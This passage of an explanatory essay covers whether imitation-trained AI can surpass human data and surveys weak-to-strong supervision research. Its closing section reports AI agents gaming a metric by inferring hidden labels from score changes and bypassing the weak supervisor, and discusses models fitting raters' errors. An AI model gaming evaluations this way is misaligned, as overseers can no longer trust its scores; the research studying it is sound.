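Suppose 60 per cent of players choose move A and win 40 per cent of the time, while 40 per cent choose move B and win 60 per cent of the time. Multiplying each move's share by its win rate gives 0.24 for both, so a model told in advance that the player wins would choose each move half the time. The better move's share rises from 40 to 50 per cent at temperature 1. Shlomi thought that a good enough predictor would play superhuman chess this way. However, the win rates come from human games, so a move that wins only if a superhuman player follows it up would have a low estimated chance of winning. ChessFormer could not have used this method, because Zhang and colleagues trained it on games in which the result came after the moves.

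The list of hashes shows another way both claims can hold. Someone who writes such a list puts the right text after every hash. Proposition 1 measures experts only by their output, so this "expert" has a perfect score at reversing hashes, although the person could not reverse one if asked. A perfect imitator only ties with the expert, as Proposition 1 requires, but it can do something no human can. The proposition limits the imitator to the quality of the text, and people can write text beyond their own abilities if they know the answer before they write the question.

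People can also copy text from elsewhere. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a forum post with an argument similar to Yudkowsky's, gives the example of games between copies of the chess engine Stockfish. A model would need superhuman chess ability to predict these games well, even if a person typed them in. The post suggests imagining that the whole universe wrote the internet, and that humans are just the part of it that touches the keyboard.

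### The case for a practical ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitation has a ceiling in practice. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for results and needs no human examples of the answer. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human skills to a competent level, but think that by itself it "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas.

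Silver and Sutton expect developers to run out of useful data, since most of the text that could improve a strong model has been used in training or soon will be. More fundamentally, they argue that existing data cannot contain new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs. An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have learned Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton write that an agent that doesn't interact with the world in this way becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

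Silver and Sutton see the same limit when people rate a model's answers, because an expert who judges a plan before anyone has tried it cannot reward a strategy whose value they don't recognize. They prefer rewards that measure consequences, such as students' exam results for a teaching assistant or measured strength for a new material. Human opinions can still count if they report a consequence. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's view of the recipe.

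Their main example among recent systems is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then used reinforcement learning to generate about 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Brahe's journal is evidence against part of this argument, because it shows that human records can contain a law that no human has noticed. The AI in Silver and Sutton's example learns from ancient reasoning, but one that also had ancient records of the sky could check that reasoning against them. Their argument is stronger when nobody has made the necessary observation. A model could not have learned from text written before 1610 that Jupiter has moons, because nobody had yet seen them through a telescope. Silver and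 Sutton also state that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but give no figures.

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to put this argument into practice. Its investor Sequoia Capital writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. Its success would show that AI can do without imitating humans, but would leave open how far imitation alone can go.

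### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

One commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested prompting a future model with "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively". A good enough predictor might continue with a valid proof, even if nobody in its training data could have written one. In 2026 an AI helped find such a proof, though by a more complicated route.

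The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2 per cent of them lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6 per cent. Claude drew on decades of work by mathematicians, and Anthropic did not expect its techniques to lead to a full proof.

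Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

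Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. An AI that starts from human text can therefore go beyond what any human has managed, whether the proof combines known ideas or contains new ones. But this doesn't show that imitation was enough. Claude, like the other leading models, also goes through reinforcement learning after pretraining. It worked with an expert mathematician, and Lean made it possible to reject failed attempts. Yudkowsky's remark about testable problems fits Silver and Sutton's argument at least as well as his own from 2023, because rewards are easy to give for a problem with a definite test. One reviewer of his essay had already called the question of a model trained only on human text "academic in 2024", since developers were by then adding so many other kinds of training.

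How much pretraining contributes depends on whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only brings out those already present. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average will usually fail on a single attempt, but has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256.

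The models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied mostly makes models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce. On this view, reinforcement learning works rather like the low temperature in the ChessFormer experiments, since both concentrate probability on a few of the outputs a model has learned. But a reward favours the correct output rather than the most popular one, so it could lead a model to play the winning chess move that only 30 per cent of players find.

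*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion after running reinforcement learning for much longer, for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, and smaller in areas where it was already strong, such as mathematics. But both studies used models far smaller than today's leading systems, and repeated failure cannot prove that an ability is absent. A model that solves a problem once in a million tries would fail all 256 attempts 99.97 per cent of the time.

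## What it means for supervising models stronger than their trainers

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgment. People compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human raters could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

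Superalignment means getting AI systems much more capable than humans to do what humans intend. If models can exceed the people they learn from, those people will have to supervise work they cannot fully check. A model that copies their judgments may also copy their mistakes.

### A small model in place of the human

Burns's team at OpenAI, which first released the work in December 2023, could not test this on models far beyond human ability, so they put a weak model in the human's place. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model (trained it further on one task) using correct answers, then had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels alone. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining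 the smallest. Weak-to-strong generalization is when the large model, the student, outperforms its supervisor.

They measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent right, the student 72 and the ceiling model 80. The student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.6. A student with that PGR can still copy most of the supervisor's mistakes. If these are yes-or-no questions and the student keeps all of the supervisor's correct answers, it has fixed 12 of every 40 mistakes and copied the other 28.

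| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About half for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
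| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the ratings: a gain of roughly 10–20% |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the results were worst on the preference task, the one developers use to train chatbots. On chess puzzles, the PGR also fell as the student grew, which is a bad sign for supervising stronger models. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain human supervision will not be enough to align superhuman models.

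They also found direct signs of copying. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so some of that agreement must have been on wrong answers. Students began to pick up the supervisor's errors before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping the training at the best moment improved the results significantly, but the team needed the correct answers to find that moment. More encouragingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did.

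The team say their results may be too optimistic, partly because GPT-4 had never practised predicting what GPT-2 would say. A future model that has read a great deal of human text will, like Yudkowsky's actress, be very good at predicting what a human rater will say. If it learns to predict the rater, it will fit the labels better than a model that gives the true answer, because it will also reproduce the rater's mistakes.

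The other reason is that the pretraining text probably contained questions much like the test questions, so the supervisor only had to bring out knowledge people had already written down. A model may also have latent superhuman abilities that its training data has no examples of, and these may be harder to elicit. As a partial check, the team had an old image classifier supervise newer models that had learned from images without labels. The PGR was still between about 40 and 60 per cent.

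### How this differs from beating weak chess players

ChessFormer learned from scratch by imitating many players, whose separate errors cancelled out. The strong student instead draws on its pretraining and learns from one supervisor, whose errors are often systematic. Zhang and colleagues mention the link between the two cases in a single sentence, while reviewing earlier work on groups of diverse learners.

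With only one supervisor, no others can outvote a consistent mistake, and a low temperature would only make the student repeat it more reliably. In the chess-puzzle experiment, Burns's team took the supervisor's moves at temperature zero, which removed random variation between samples before the student's training began.

A student can still discard errors that look random to it. The LessWrong post *weak to strong generalization* compares these errors to typos in a textbook. A model that cannot predict where the typos fall may still learn how common they are and produce typos at a similar rate. Following Burns's team, the post argues that strong students do better because pretraining has already given them the ability they need. For purely random typos, a low temperature would also work, as it does for the erratic player in Proposition 3.

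The logic of Proposition 1 also applies to a single supervisor, because the average of the experts is then just that supervisor and a perfect copy gets the same score. A model can therefore do better only if something prevents it from copying perfectly. Low-temperature sampling does this in ChessFormer, and prior knowledge or stopping training early can do it in a strong student.

ChessFormer's rating gain does not predict how well a pretrained model would do under one mistaken supervisor. Nor does a high PGR show that weak data can create an ability from scratch, because PGR's ceiling is the strong model's own performance when trained on correct answers.

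### Limits from theory

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025), Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues showed that a student can beat its teacher without any pretraining. Their models are small networks in which the first layer stays random and only the last layer learns, and the student has many more units than the teacher. They also proved that in a broad class of such models, including ones where the student has pretrained features, the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does. A strong student cannot reach a small error if its teacher is barely better than chance.

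Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, make the limit precise for the same kind of network. They measure squared error on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. On this scale, the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's. For a target made of one simple pattern, a teacher's error s splits into two parts:

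s = s² + s(1 − s)

Suppose the teacher's error is 0.1. Its labels then understate the true pattern by a tenth on average, which accounts for 0.1², or 0.01, of the error. The other 0.09 comes from accidental patterns created by the teacher's random first layer. The student learns the true pattern, which is strong and simple, long before the accidental ones, so stopping training at the right time avoids most of the 0.09. The student can't avoid the 0.01, because the labels consistently understate the true pattern. If the teacher's error is 0.9, the best possible student still has an error of 0.81.

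If training never stops, the student ends up with exactly the teacher's error. The right time to stop depends on the target, which a real supervisor may not know. When the target mixes several patterns, those patterns may need different stopping times. These results are for models that predict numbers, and they rest on an approximation supported mainly by simulations. They do not directly give a maximum PGR for language models.

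Stopping early is one way to filter out a teacher's errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a student can also make up for a teacher that fitted its own data too closely, if the student's training penalises large coefficients more heavily than the teacher's did.

### Whether pretraining is necessary

Two papers seem to disagree about what a student needs to beat its teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026) that language models need pretraining to do so. Zeinalpour and Najafi describe in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (September 2026) a student that beats its teacher without pretraining, early stopping or more capacity than the teacher.

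In the model that Yao and colleagues study, the student has to find one direction in a d-dimensional space. A random starting direction has a correlation of about 1/√d with the right one, or about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. The concept is also "hard", meaning it has no simple overall trend for the student to follow. For such a concept, Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier proof that a student starting at random learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. Pretraining places the student close enough to the right direction that training on the weak labels moves it closer, until the supervisor's bias stops further progress.

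They then tested 154 checkpoints (saved stages of pretraining) of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, each supervised by a smaller model from the same family. The earliest checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones did, and performance then levelled off. However, the researchers trained only a linear readout on top of each frozen model, so a model that had not yet formed the relevant concept could not form it during this training. The test shows that a readout needs good pretrained features, but it did not examine whether full fine-tuning could build them.

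Zeinalpour and Najafi use ordinary linear regression. A teacher estimates p coefficients from noisy data, and a student then fits the teacher's predictions on m new inputs. If m is at least p, the student can reconstruct the teacher exactly, including its errors. If m is smaller than p, the student recovers only part of the teacher's solution, mainly in the directions where the inputs vary most. It does better than the teacher if the signal is concentrated in those directions and much of the noise lies elsewhere. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the student loses signal along with noise and does no better than the teacher.

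In one simulation with 400 coefficients, the student did worse than its teacher with fewer than about 17 labels and better with more, until the advantage vanished at 400 labels. In a noisier simulation, the student did better than its teacher with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again after that. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models in which too many teacher labels also eventually removed the student's advantage.

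Both results hold in their own models because the two students face different problems. In linear regression, the student can calculate the solution directly, so its starting point doesn't matter. In the model of Yao and colleagues, the student has to learn in small steps, and from a random start it gets almost no guidance. They claim that pretraining is necessary for language models, but accept that a student can beat its teacher without it in some theoretical settings. Equal capacity is also a special case. When Zeinalpour and Najafi give the teacher and student different random features, the student can beat the teacher only if it has more features.

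### What experiments have achieved

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tried to remove the weak teacher's mistakes before training the student. (This is Alvin Zhang, not Edwin.) They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each of its answers was correct, and kept only the answers the network rated most likely to be correct. In one general-knowledge test, the teacher scored 52.6 per cent and the student had 14 billion parameters.

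| Training of the 14-billion-parameter student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% |
| Weak labels on which two teachers agreed | 85.1% |
| Most trusted weak labels | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% |

The trusted labels worked as well as correct ones. The table also shows that PGR can make weak supervision look more effective than it is. The student scored 79.4 per cent before this training, which is already a PGR of 0.78 by Burns's formula. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring gains from the student's starting score. By that measure, the random weak labels produced 87 per cent of the gain that correct ones did.

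The labels that two teachers agreed on are the closest thing here to Zhang's majority vote. They worked better than random labels for five of the eight students, but worse for the three largest Qwen students. Two teachers are very few for a vote, and they may make the same mistakes.

The trust network also needs correct answers to learn from. These can come from easier or better-studied questions of the same type, but the network became less reliable on a different type of task. Human supervisors could use the method only where they can check related work and where the signs of a correct answer don't change as the work gets harder.

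The largest reported jump in PGR came in April 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which chat answers people prefer, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, so both were tiny by current standards.

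The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while a second one worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen's team then used Anthropic's production training system to try a third method, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4. This method compares each weak label with the strong model's opinion, estimates when the supervisor is reliable, and corrects the labels. On Sonnet 4 it added half a percentage point, which is within the noise, because the strong model's preferences between answers were too faint to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw these preferences out, since they asked the model to choose between A and B without reasoning first. They did not report a production test of the method that reached 0.97, so whether it would work there is unknown.

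### Hope and warning

The hopeful reading is that students need not inherit their supervisors' errors. The best argument for this is that a weak supervisor doesn't have to teach a strong model anything new. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code does what the user asked, so people only need to train it to report this, and labels that are right most of the time might be enough. People could then use that model to judge work they cannot judge themselves, or to help supervise a slightly stronger model, and so on up a chain. The chess-puzzle results give some support to the idea of a chain, although Burns's team saw only small gains from chains on language tasks and none on the preference task.

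A model can become too capable for its supervisors to check even when no superhuman data goes into training, so developers can't rely on leaving out expert material to cap its skill. ChessFormer 1000 exceeded the rating cap on its training data, and the small models in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* gave answers that no single expert could have checked. Both cases are modest, but a supervisor who judges a model's abilities by the quality of its data may underestimate it and so check it too lightly.

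Both readings depend on the fact that a student can depart from its labels. In these experiments, researchers had the correct answers and could see that most departures were improvements. A supervisor without those answers can see only that the model disagrees with the labels. The model's answer may correct a mistake, or it may reflect some preference of the model's own. Rewarding the model for confidence in its own answers, the remedy that worked best on language tasks, would reinforce the answer in either case.

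Higher scores on tasks with known answers therefore do not show that a model has the goals its developers intended. A model whose goal is to be right and one whose goal is only to score well can give identical answers whenever someone can grade them. Wen's agents found ways to score well without behaving as intended. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so some changed one answer at a time and worked out the hidden labels from whether the score rose. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked instead of using the weak supervisor. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The researchers could still understand the methods their agents proposed, but they expect that to become harder if developers reward only results.
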